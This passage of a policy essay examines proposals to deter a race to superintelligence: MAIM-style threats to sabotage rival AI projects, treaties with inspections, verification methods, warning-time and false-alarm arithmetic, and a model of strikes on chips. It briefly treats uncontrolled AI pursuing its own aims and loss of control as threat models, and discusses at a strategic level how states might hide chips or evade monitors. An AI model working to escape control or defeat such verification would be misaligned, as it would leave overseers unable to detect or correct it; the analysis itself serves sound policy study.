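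Their more serious objection is that a rival can deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer risking American domination to risking a nuclear war. A later section discusses a quantitative model of such strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison with MAD is misleading, because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating after an attack. The saboteur therefore does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and its threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. This explains why two of the differences do not matter, but not how China should respond to the American nuclear threat.

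Their example of pre-emption is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and make it give up the programme through negotiation have not succeeded. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

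Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would help even against a government determined to continue its project. That government would have to spend money and time protecting the project, and would be less likely to choose the most dangerous methods if those drew the heaviest sabotage. If it also refused talks and inspections, its rivals would know it was hostile. The last point is doubtful, because a government with no wish to dominate anyone might also fortify its data centres if a rival kept threatening to sabotage them.

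### Who is the aggressor?

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, it is the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence that acts unilaterally and coercively, and others could treat its attempt as an act of war. They argue that a promise to use the system peacefully would not help, because a rival such as Russia would have no reason to believe the United States.

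They concede that few people now see building a superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect norms to adapt, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the objection that governments lack the foresight to act, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units already prepare attacks on it as part of their job.

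The argument about aggression works only if the attacker can recognise a bid for dominance. Each government is likely to call its own project defensive, and both might be sincere. As for norms, people accepted nuclear deterrence after they had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They may not see what superintelligence can do until it is too late to stop the project.

Rendall and colleagues think leaders without concrete evidence will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI systems were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If they are right, the threat becomes believable only at the stage Abecassis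 considers too late.

### Delaney's estimates

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later separated the prediction from the recommendation. It divides the prediction into three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China makes the threats. Each claim's probability is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
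|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | It may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in protected sites |

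Multiplying the three probabilities gives $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$, or about a one-in-four chance that MAIM works roughly as predicted. These probabilities are one researcher's judgments. Raising each by just ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

The second claim also counts only delays caused by attacks. If the United States slowed down because it feared an attack that never came, deterrence would have worked, but the claim would be false. The estimate may therefore understate the chance that the threats would work.

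Delaney treats whether governments should want MAIM as a separate question. He thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one values a future shared with China. He also thinks a standoff could last only with good verification, because otherwise each side would feel pressure to cheat first.

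### What inspectors would have to do

The inspectors' main job would be to clear harmless sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 large data centres house a dangerous project. Spies flag 45 of these, but they also flag 95 of the 950 harmless ones. If a government attacked every flagged site, about two in three attacks would hit a harmless one. If inspectors could first clear nine-tenths of the flagged harmless sites without clearing any dangerous ones, about 10 harmless sites would remain alongside the 45 dangerous ones, and fewer than one in five attacks would hit a harmless site.

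For inspections to work as a safeguard, inspectors would have to find out quickly how the chips are used. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a game in which two governments choose whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring can change this, but a government caught cheating loses less if it is caught late, so late discovery is a weaker deterrent.

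Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to lead governments to accept inspections that they would otherwise be slow to agree to. A government with nothing to hide would gain from opening its data centres, since this lowers the risk of a mistaken attack. Refusal would then look suspicious, and pressure would grow on everyone to allow inspections.

But an innocent government might have good reasons to refuse an inspection. The plan that calls for inspections also urges states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks and mentions using insiders to tamper with models. An inspector from the rival country would be well placed to do that, and so would inspection software that the rival had helped to write. A government might also refuse out of political distrust. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News, in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, that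 Beijing sees calls to slow AI down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Beijing would probably be even more suspicious of an inspection demanded under threat of sabotage.

Two states that threaten each other might still let inspectors count chips and check declared sites, since this reveals little about the models. Finding out whether the AI systems at those sites are designing their own successors would require access to a developer's most valuable code. Unless both governments trusted an inspector or a verification system with that code, they would still depend on spies to judge whether this was happening, and that judgment could lead to an attack.

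## The case for inspections without a threat of force

Some critics of armed backing also fear a race to superintelligence, but they think threatening data centres would make war more likely. They disagree about what to do instead. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman want a treaty against building superintelligence, with inspections but no announced use of force. Several analysts at RAND would not limit AI development at all. They would rely on promises, openness and strong defences, and inspections would fit this approach mainly as a way to reassure a rival.

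### RAND's objections to mutual sabotage

Soon after MAIM was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's later summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the basic threat is not credible. This objection is weaker against the sabotage of a single project, which is what Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly have in mind.

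The RAND analysts also think the threat of force could speed up the race. A country that finished its superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack, so it would have a reason to hurry. Retaliation in kind might not deter the attacker, because a government losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own data centres if its rival lost better ones.

Their most serious worry, which Jason Ross Arnold shares, is that a government would misread its rival's progress and start a war. They call such a standoff a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both would keep a first strike ready.

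### Protect, threaten or reassure

Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) classifies the ways a government could prevent an attack on its AI projects. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

A government can *protect* its projects by guarding, hiding or hardening them, or by keeping spare capacity. A company with copies of its model at six sites loses little when a missile destroys one of them. But protection costs money up front, and the attacker can strike whatever the defender left exposed. Protection also does little to deter cheap attacks, because a rival may try a cyberattack that costs almost nothing even if it will probably fail. Mueller also counts attacks on a rival's weapons as protection, so protection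 can involve force.

A government can also threaten to retaliate. This may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for a large military. A missile attack on many American data centres would carry a risk of nuclear war, and even a small risk of that should deter an attacker. Minor sabotage carries much less risk, and the saboteur may hope that nobody traces it.

The remaining approach is to reassure the rival, so that leaving the project alone looks better than attacking it. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a warning, because its leaders started a disastrous war when they thought their position was desperate. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same. To reassure them, American and Chinese companies could develop some AI together, or the United States could open its projects to scrutiny or even deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable.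 Any of these promises could be broken later, so Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well.

These approaches can conflict. A data centre left open to attack as a reassurance is poorly protected, and sharing technology may help a rival to attack. Mueller favours spare capacity and better methods of tracing attacks, since neither threatens anyone. He also points out that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies make the breakthroughs, then steal or copy them and try to use them better.

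### RAND's alternatives

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, it would prepare for harm from AI by strengthening cyber defences, protecting infrastructure and planning how to run essential services when systems fail.

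The proposal depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing and goods would need manufacturing, so a lead in AI might take years to become a lead in weapons. If he is right, no government will face a moment when it must attack or accept permanent defeat. The sudden intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear would remove much of this reassurance. Mazarr acknowledges that a single, profound threshold could change how both governments see the race.

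Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and to keep as many options open as possible. They say it would neither win the race nor slow it.

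Some of these defences would make inspections harder. Mazarr wants to hide and disperse parts of the AI industry, but compute inspectors need to know where every large cluster is. A government can't hide chips from attackers and declare them to a foreign inspectorate unless it trusts the inspectorate to keep the list secret. Hardening is easier to reconcile with inspections, because inspectors can count chips just as well in a bunker. But MAIM's supporters want a rule against fortified AI projects, which hardening would break.

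### A treaty enforced by fear

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) comes closest to making a full case for inspections without armed backing. It responds to the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would still be a mistake.

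As MAIM's supporters also argue, a rival that feared for its nuclear deterrent might attack the project. Good security could stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the work, but that would give it more reason to attack. The country that finished first might also lose control of its system, because a decisive advantage requires AI abilities to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling them. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country, which could end American democracy.

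Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a *trust dilemma*. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, both governments get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints this last pair in the opposite of the usual order, but only this reading fits their text.)

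Let $q$ be the chance that the other government is holding back. Then holding back is worth $10q$, and racing is worth

$$2q + (1-q) = 1 + q.$$

Holding back is the better choice if $q$ is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, a government could be fairly suspicious of its rival and still comply. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could make cooperation possible even if they are far from perfect.

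Katzke and Futerman's treaty has no equivalent of Article XII. If inspectors caught a violation, the other governments would start racing too, leaving the violator in the race it wanted to avoid. They quote Yudkowsky's call for air strikes and reply that, once leaders understand the danger, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough".

So their treaty relies partly on the fear of being attacked. They agree with Yudkowsky that a country building superintelligence would probably provoke a conflict, but they think nobody needs to announce the attack or write it into a treaty. A government that complied would not have to accept a published right to bomb its data centres, but a potential violator would have to guess how others might respond.

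### Do leaders share the fear?

The 11% figure depends on a government believing that it would gain very little by racing alone. Suppose instead that a superintelligence under its sole control would be worth 20 and any other result of racing alone would be worth nothing, while the payoffs when both hold back or both race stay the same. The confidence the government needs that its rival will hold back then rises quickly as it becomes more optimistic that its project would produce a superintelligence it controls.

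| Chance that racing alone succeeds | Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 11% |
| 40% | 8 | 33% |
| 45% | 9 | 50% |
| 60% | 12 | No level is enough |

A leader who thinks the odds of success are better than even is back in a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but a moderately optimistic leader is easy to imagine.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of this. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore goes ahead, even though losing control would endanger everyone else's survival as well as its own. Inspections could change this decision if they lowered the estimated risk from China to less than 10%. They would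 not change the decision of a leader who thought the American system was almost certain to be safe.

The evidence on leaders' beliefs gives the argument little support. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who think this way do not expect the race to ruin them, so they have less reason to attack a rival but also little reason to accept intrusive inspections.

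Belief in a decisive advantage would not necessarily make leaders more careful. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after a simulated AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. These were exercises, and Katzke and Futerman's argument also requires leaders to believe that pursuing the advantage would be ruinous. But the participants' reaction suggests that leaders may believe in the advantage long before they believe that. A separate study, described in a RAND newsletter, found that the race to AGI could be a prisoner's dilemma, with each country pressing on because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive lead.

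### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that governments would have less reason to attack a rival's data centres if superintelligence could not make the rival dominant. He expects nuclear-armed countries to remain able to destroy an attacker's cities, however good the attacker's AI is. To escape that danger, the attacker would have to destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons first or stop every weapon launched in reply.

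A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. That involves thousands of steps, and nobody can test the whole operation beforehand. A plan with 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time would succeed only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it would still fail about once in ten attempts, and the attacker could lose several cities after one failure. The defender could make the task harder by adding decoys or moving its weapons at random.

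A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. Fearon suggests that a country could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's territory or leave them on the seabed. Russia's worries about American missile defences have already contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make an invasion extremely dangerous. By the same reasoning, a country made hugely rich by AI would still struggle to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon therefore sees less reason for panic, or for preventive attacks, if China seems about to reach AGI first.

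Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* supports much of this. AI might make submarines easier to find, but it could also direct swarms of underwater drones that imitate them. Each side would then be less sure of the nuclear balance, which could increase arms racing but might also make a first strike less tempting.

Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may believe Hendrycks and Khoja, and Mueller points out that decisions to attack depend on what leaders expect. A government might therefore bomb a data centre because it wrongly feared that the data centre would make a disarming strike possible.

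Fearon also doesn't address MIRI's main reason for backing inspections with force, which is the danger from AI systems that pursue their own aims. He says he has no considered view on such systems, and nuclear retaliation would not deter one that didn't care whether cities survived. He remarks that anyone who assumes AI has unlimited powers should want to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He sees this as a reason not to start from that assumption, but Yudkowsky comes close to accepting the conclusion.

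Fearon's argument also does not combine easily with Katzke and Futerman's. They expect leaders to hold back because superintelligence would be decisive and therefore terrifying. A leader convinced by Fearon would feel less pressure to attack, but would also be less afraid of the race. Neither argument would restrain a leader who expects superintelligence to bring dominance and is confident of controlling it. Fearon would say this leader is mistaken about dominance, and Katzke and Futerman would say the same about the danger, but governments can make both mistakes.

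### What would stop a breakout?

A leader like that might attempt a breakout, expelling the inspectors and using all the declared chips for one enormous training run. A treaty that provides no punishment needs another way to deal with this.

One reply is that the government would lose the benefits of membership. Following Mueller's advice, members could make joint research and access to new chips depend on continued compliance. This would deter a government that valued those benefits nearly as much as the forbidden model. But a leader who expected superintelligence to supply better research and chips would have little reason to fear losing those benefits.

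Another reply is to build an agreement that can survive some cheating. Suppose a dangerous model takes $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations to train and the legal limit is $10^{24}$. A violator who exceeded the limit a hundredfold would still have only a tenth of the operations needed. But at the yearly rate of improvement that MIRI assumes, even a legal run could produce the dangerous model after a little more than six years, so the agreement would also need to lower the limit over time or restrict research.

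Countries could also prepare to recover from a successful violation. A July 2026 RAND paper suggests that, in some plausible scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. How much resilience would help depends partly on how long the winner's lead lasted. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary leads from those that reinforce themselves and become lasting dominance. Resilience would be much more useful against temporary leads, and it would not help if a superintelligence killed everyone.

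Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on matching withdrawal, in which the other governments restart their own projects when they detect a violation. The violator then gains only a head start. If inspectors took three months to notice the forbidden run and the others took two months to restart, the head start would be five months. That might not matter much at an ordinary pace of progress, but if automated research made progress ten times faster, as Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine, it would equal more than four years of progress at the ordinary pace.

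The other governments could restart quickly only if they had kept their chips and research teams. A treaty that dismantled both would slow down the violator, but also everyone who wanted to catch up. If the main danger is that any superintelligence would kill everyone, racing to match the violator would add more projects that might build one. The prospect of that race could still deter a violator who shared this fear, but carrying out the threat after the violation had begun would make the danger worse.

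Faster inspections would shorten the head start without removing it. Even if inspectors discovered the run on its first day, the two months spent restarting would, at the tenfold pace, leave the violator 20 months ahead.

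## Could inspectors detect a violation in time without exposing targets?

Other governments have to know about a violation before they can respond to it, whether with an air strike or by restarting their own projects. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check that declared training runs match their declarations, that no chips at known data centres are doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

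### What each method can establish

On-site visits are the most mature method. Inspectors can count chips, check whether they are running and question the staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates such visits "currently deployable", but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also describes a much stricter audit that nobody can carry out yet, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

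Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed those below. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors could not use satellites to enforce MIRI's limit of 16. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tries to conceal them.

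Electricity records can also point to large sites. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which a utility would notice. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock, so a high reading is mainly useful for deciding where inspectors should look. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether finer measurements can show that chips are training a model, which is still a research question.

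Chip tracking works better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each. Tracking also cannot show what a chip is computing.

On-chip attestation is meant to fill that gap. The chip produces a signed record of its work, which an inspector can check later. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most complete view of how chips are used, but it has unsolved technical problems, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Network taps and power sensors attached to existing chips would avoid some of the replacement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between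 a data centre and the outside world, so that the two sides need not agree on a processor they both trust. It does not cover how to find undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to circumvent both on-chip and attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Because the tools that could monitor a data centre's work continuously are unfinished, inspectors would for now rely mostly on visits and human sources.

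### Warning time

*Warning time* is the period between the discovery of a violation and the completion of the forbidden model. Once the model is complete, an attack may come too late, because the violating government can copy it to other sites. Warning time therefore has to be longer than the time other governments need to confirm the evidence, try milder measures and decide whether to use force.

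Cluster size matters a great deal. The table assumes that H100s run at half speed and, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes $10^{27}$ operations to train.

| Chips | Time to pass MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ | Time to reach $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |

A site with 100,000 chips would exceed MIRI's limit within hours but would need more than seven months to finish the dangerous model, which is an argument for a low limit. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey ban training only above $10^{27}$ operations, so this site's run would exceed their limit just as the model was finished. However, both would require a licence from $10^{25}$ operations, which an unlicensed run at this site would pass in 2.3 days.

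Suppose inspectors discover the run when the government next has to update its chip register, 90 days after the run began. About 140 days remain. If the coalition needs 30 days for a challenge inspection, 60 for sanctions and negotiation, and 30 to decide on an attack and prepare it, it has about 20 days to spare.

A year later, if algorithms improve at the rate MIRI assumes, the same model needs only a third as many operations to train, and the run ends after 77 days, before the register is due. If continuous monitoring raised an alarm on day five, 72 days would remain, still too few for all three steps. The coalition would have to skip sanctions and negotiation, which Article XII allows in time-sensitive situations.

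These decision times are invented, and governments can move much faster. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba six days after he learned of the Soviet missiles there. But he had photographs of the missiles, while a coalition responding to a suspected training run might have only a power reading and a gap in a register.

### False alarms

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Suppose there are 1,000, and one of them houses a forbidden run. If a monitoring system has a 95% chance of flagging that site and a 2% chance of flagging each of the others, it would flag about 20 compliant sites. Each alarm would have less than a 5% chance of being genuine.

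A second check with the same error rates, applied only to flagged sites, would raise that chance to 69%. A third would raise it to 99%. But three checks in a row would also clear the violating site about one time in seven, and each check would use up warning time.

The calculation also assumes that the checks go wrong independently. Two methods that rely on power readings might both misclassify the same harmless workload. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification, including interviews and national intelligence alongside the technical methods.

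A government might also refuse the second check. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation practice already allows others to presume guilt from a refusal. But in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) write that Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

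### What an attacker could learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain such refusals with a general theory. An arms control agreement has to be transparent enough for the monitoring side to detect cheating, but secure enough that that side does not learn how to win a war against the state it inspects. If the inspections needed to confirm compliance would reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

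Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a secret project succeeds within one period, and $\tau$ the chance that inspectors detect it in that period if it has not yet succeeded. Let $k$ be the project's cost and $G$ the government's gain from success, compared with what it gets after being caught. Finally, let $S$ be what both sides together save by avoiding conflict, which is the most the monitoring side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, the government complies if

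$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

The left side is the reward the government can expect to lose by cheating. The government loses the reward if inspectors catch the project before it succeeds, and also if it succeeds, because success soon becomes public. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost.

Suppose $S$ is 100, $G$ is 300 and $k$ is 2. If a project has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors need at least a 20% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need at least a 47.5% chance. Monitoring would have to become much more intrusive as AI projects became faster.

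Suppose that inspections open enough to detect more than 30% of projects per period would reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather attack than keep the agreement. A deal is then possible for the slower project, at any detection rate between 20% and 30%, but no level of inspection satisfies both governments for the faster one.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors may miss a violation, but they never accuse a compliant government. Allowing for mistaken accusations would probably leave even less room for agreement, since a compliant government would also have to fear being attacked by mistake.

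An inspector in a data centre would learn which halls hold the most valuable chips, where the power comes in, how the cooling works and what would keep the site running if either failed. Anyone planning sabotage or an air strike would want the same information. The locations of the largest sites are usually known already, because they show up in satellite images. But MIRI's register would also list smaller sites that nobody could find from space.

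Backing inspections with military force makes this exposure more dangerous. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would each receive everything the inspectors collected and have a treaty right to attack violators.

The harm from exposure also differs between countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal less of value where private companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them. They expect a harsher trade-off between detection and exposure where the government is secretive or the military runs the facilities. By that reasoning, China would probably give away more than the United States by opening similar data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors see less besides the chips.

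### The "dead zone" for arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments can open AI to inspection without exposing their other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* sets out their theory of technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation if the two uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection reveals more if the technology is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in a "dead zone".

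In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI there. The same system might plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, and inspectors might have to examine its code and training data to know which. That examination would also reveal commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, visit a fairly separate industry and learn little about the host's conventional forces from access to a power reactor.

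Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or special hardware. Members would allow access to military AI technology only to those who followed these rules. They say this would work only if the first country to build AGI did not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its rivals. Supporters of armed backing, however, fear such an advantage, or a superintelligence that nobody controls.

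The dead-zone argument is stronger against some rules than others. MIRI's treaty would ban all training above its limit, regardless of who did it or why, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was civilian or military. Counting chips, or confirming that they are switched off, would reveal fairly little about software. But if the chips are allowed to run, inspectors need to know what they are computing, which could expose the work of a bank or an intelligence agency.

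Harack and colleagues accept that this trade-off is the central political problem for some agreements, but think technology can ease it. They propose installing simple verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Computations there could confirm that a declared run followed the rules without showing either government the model, code or data. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. If that effort began in early 2027, it would finish around 2032.

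Inspection methods that protect the information on the chips would matter a great deal if they worked, because in Coe and Vaynman's theory a deal is always possible when monitoring does not weaken the monitored side, however strong the temptation to cheat. But these methods do much less to hide the building. Whoever installed the hardware and checked it for tampering would see the halls and the power supply, so the monitored side might still worry about an air strike even if it stopped worrying about stolen code.

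### How much uncertainty is acceptable?

One way to reduce exposure is to send inspectors less often and rely more on instruments. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. International institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate that states did when inspecting each other. The IAEA, for example, keeps cameras running permanently and seals in place at declared facilities. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47% of the time.

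Based on this comparison, they propose an AI inspectorate that would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual readings could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments have often hesitated to request one when the suspect had a powerful ally. The comparison, produced at a two-day research event, counts what treaties contained rather than how many violations inspectors caught, so it cannot show that remote monitoring works better. Automatic triggers would also produce false alarms, perhaps 20 for every real violation if they resembled the system in the earlier example.

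Andersson Sundén and colleagues mention other problems. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. The people best able to recognise a forbidden training run could also earn far more at the companies under inspection. Inspectors at the existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

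Technical measurements cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, rather than results of a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

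Suppose one of 20 suspicious tremors in a year had been a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 35% chance. Seismologists could have calculated those figures but could not have determined whether 35% was enough.

Political change may make governments more willing to accept the risk. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. Rivals that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings may choose one with light monitoring.

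Daley doubts that better technology would end the argument over AI. Better analysis would detect more violations, but it would also let a rival infer more secrets from the same data. Domestic opponents could also use any remaining doubt to demand more access. He considers a more limited bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let a joint body monitor them, without capping development. This would be meant to give each side warning of what the other was doing.

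Governments could accept weaker evidence under such a bargain than under a treaty backed by force. In the example of the 1,000 data centres, an alarm with a 5% chance of being genuine would justify telephoning the other government to ask. After the second check raised that chance to 69%, an air strike would still have nearly a one-in-three chance of hitting an innocent site.

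## Would force stop a violator, and would the threat be believed?

Even if inspectors have confirmed a violation and everyone agrees which building houses the forbidden training run, attacking that building might not stop the project, because the violator can move the work to other chips. The threat of attack also might not deter a violator who doesn't believe it.

These problems make each other worse. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to cheat, a strike had an 80% chance of stopping the project. If inspectors caught 90% of violations in time, the government complied as long as it put the chance of a strike above about 63%. If a strike had only a 30% chance of stopping the project, the government would have to be about 99% sure of a strike before it complied.

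### A model of attacks on AI chips

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long attacks on chips would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. It measures progress in "effective compute", the number of arithmetic operations a developer can perform, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. Switching to an algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles effective compute.

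The model combines a forecast of the world's chip stock with estimates of each country's share. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, because the modeller assumes that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. More chips also let developers run more experiments and so improve their algorithms faster. An attack removes some of the chips, and the delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach a given level of effective compute.

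| Level of attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the chip supply | Little delay from hitting data centres; up to nearly ten times as much from hitting supply, if done early |
| Medium | Both at once | Not much more delay at best, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Maximal | Both, plus 90% of new chips every month afterwards | The longest delay |

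Overall, the modeller expects an attack to cause a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Even a conservative count includes several dozen targets, many of them on the mainland of a nuclear power.

The victim can also recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives its leading company nine-tenths of those chips and nine-tenths of all later deliveries, and the company uses them all for AI research. This nearly offsets the losses from a medium attack. After an attack on the chip supply alone, the leading company may even have more chips than it would have had without the attack.

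### Why the delay is short

A country that is still building data centres soon replaces chips destroyed in an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that it has 100 units of chips and expects to double its stock every year. If an attack destroys 90 units but the 100 new units planned for the next year still arrive, the country ends that year with 110.

| Stock the project needs | Time without an attack | Time after an attack | Delay |
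|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 months | 18.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 400 | 24 months | 27.5 months | 3.5 months |
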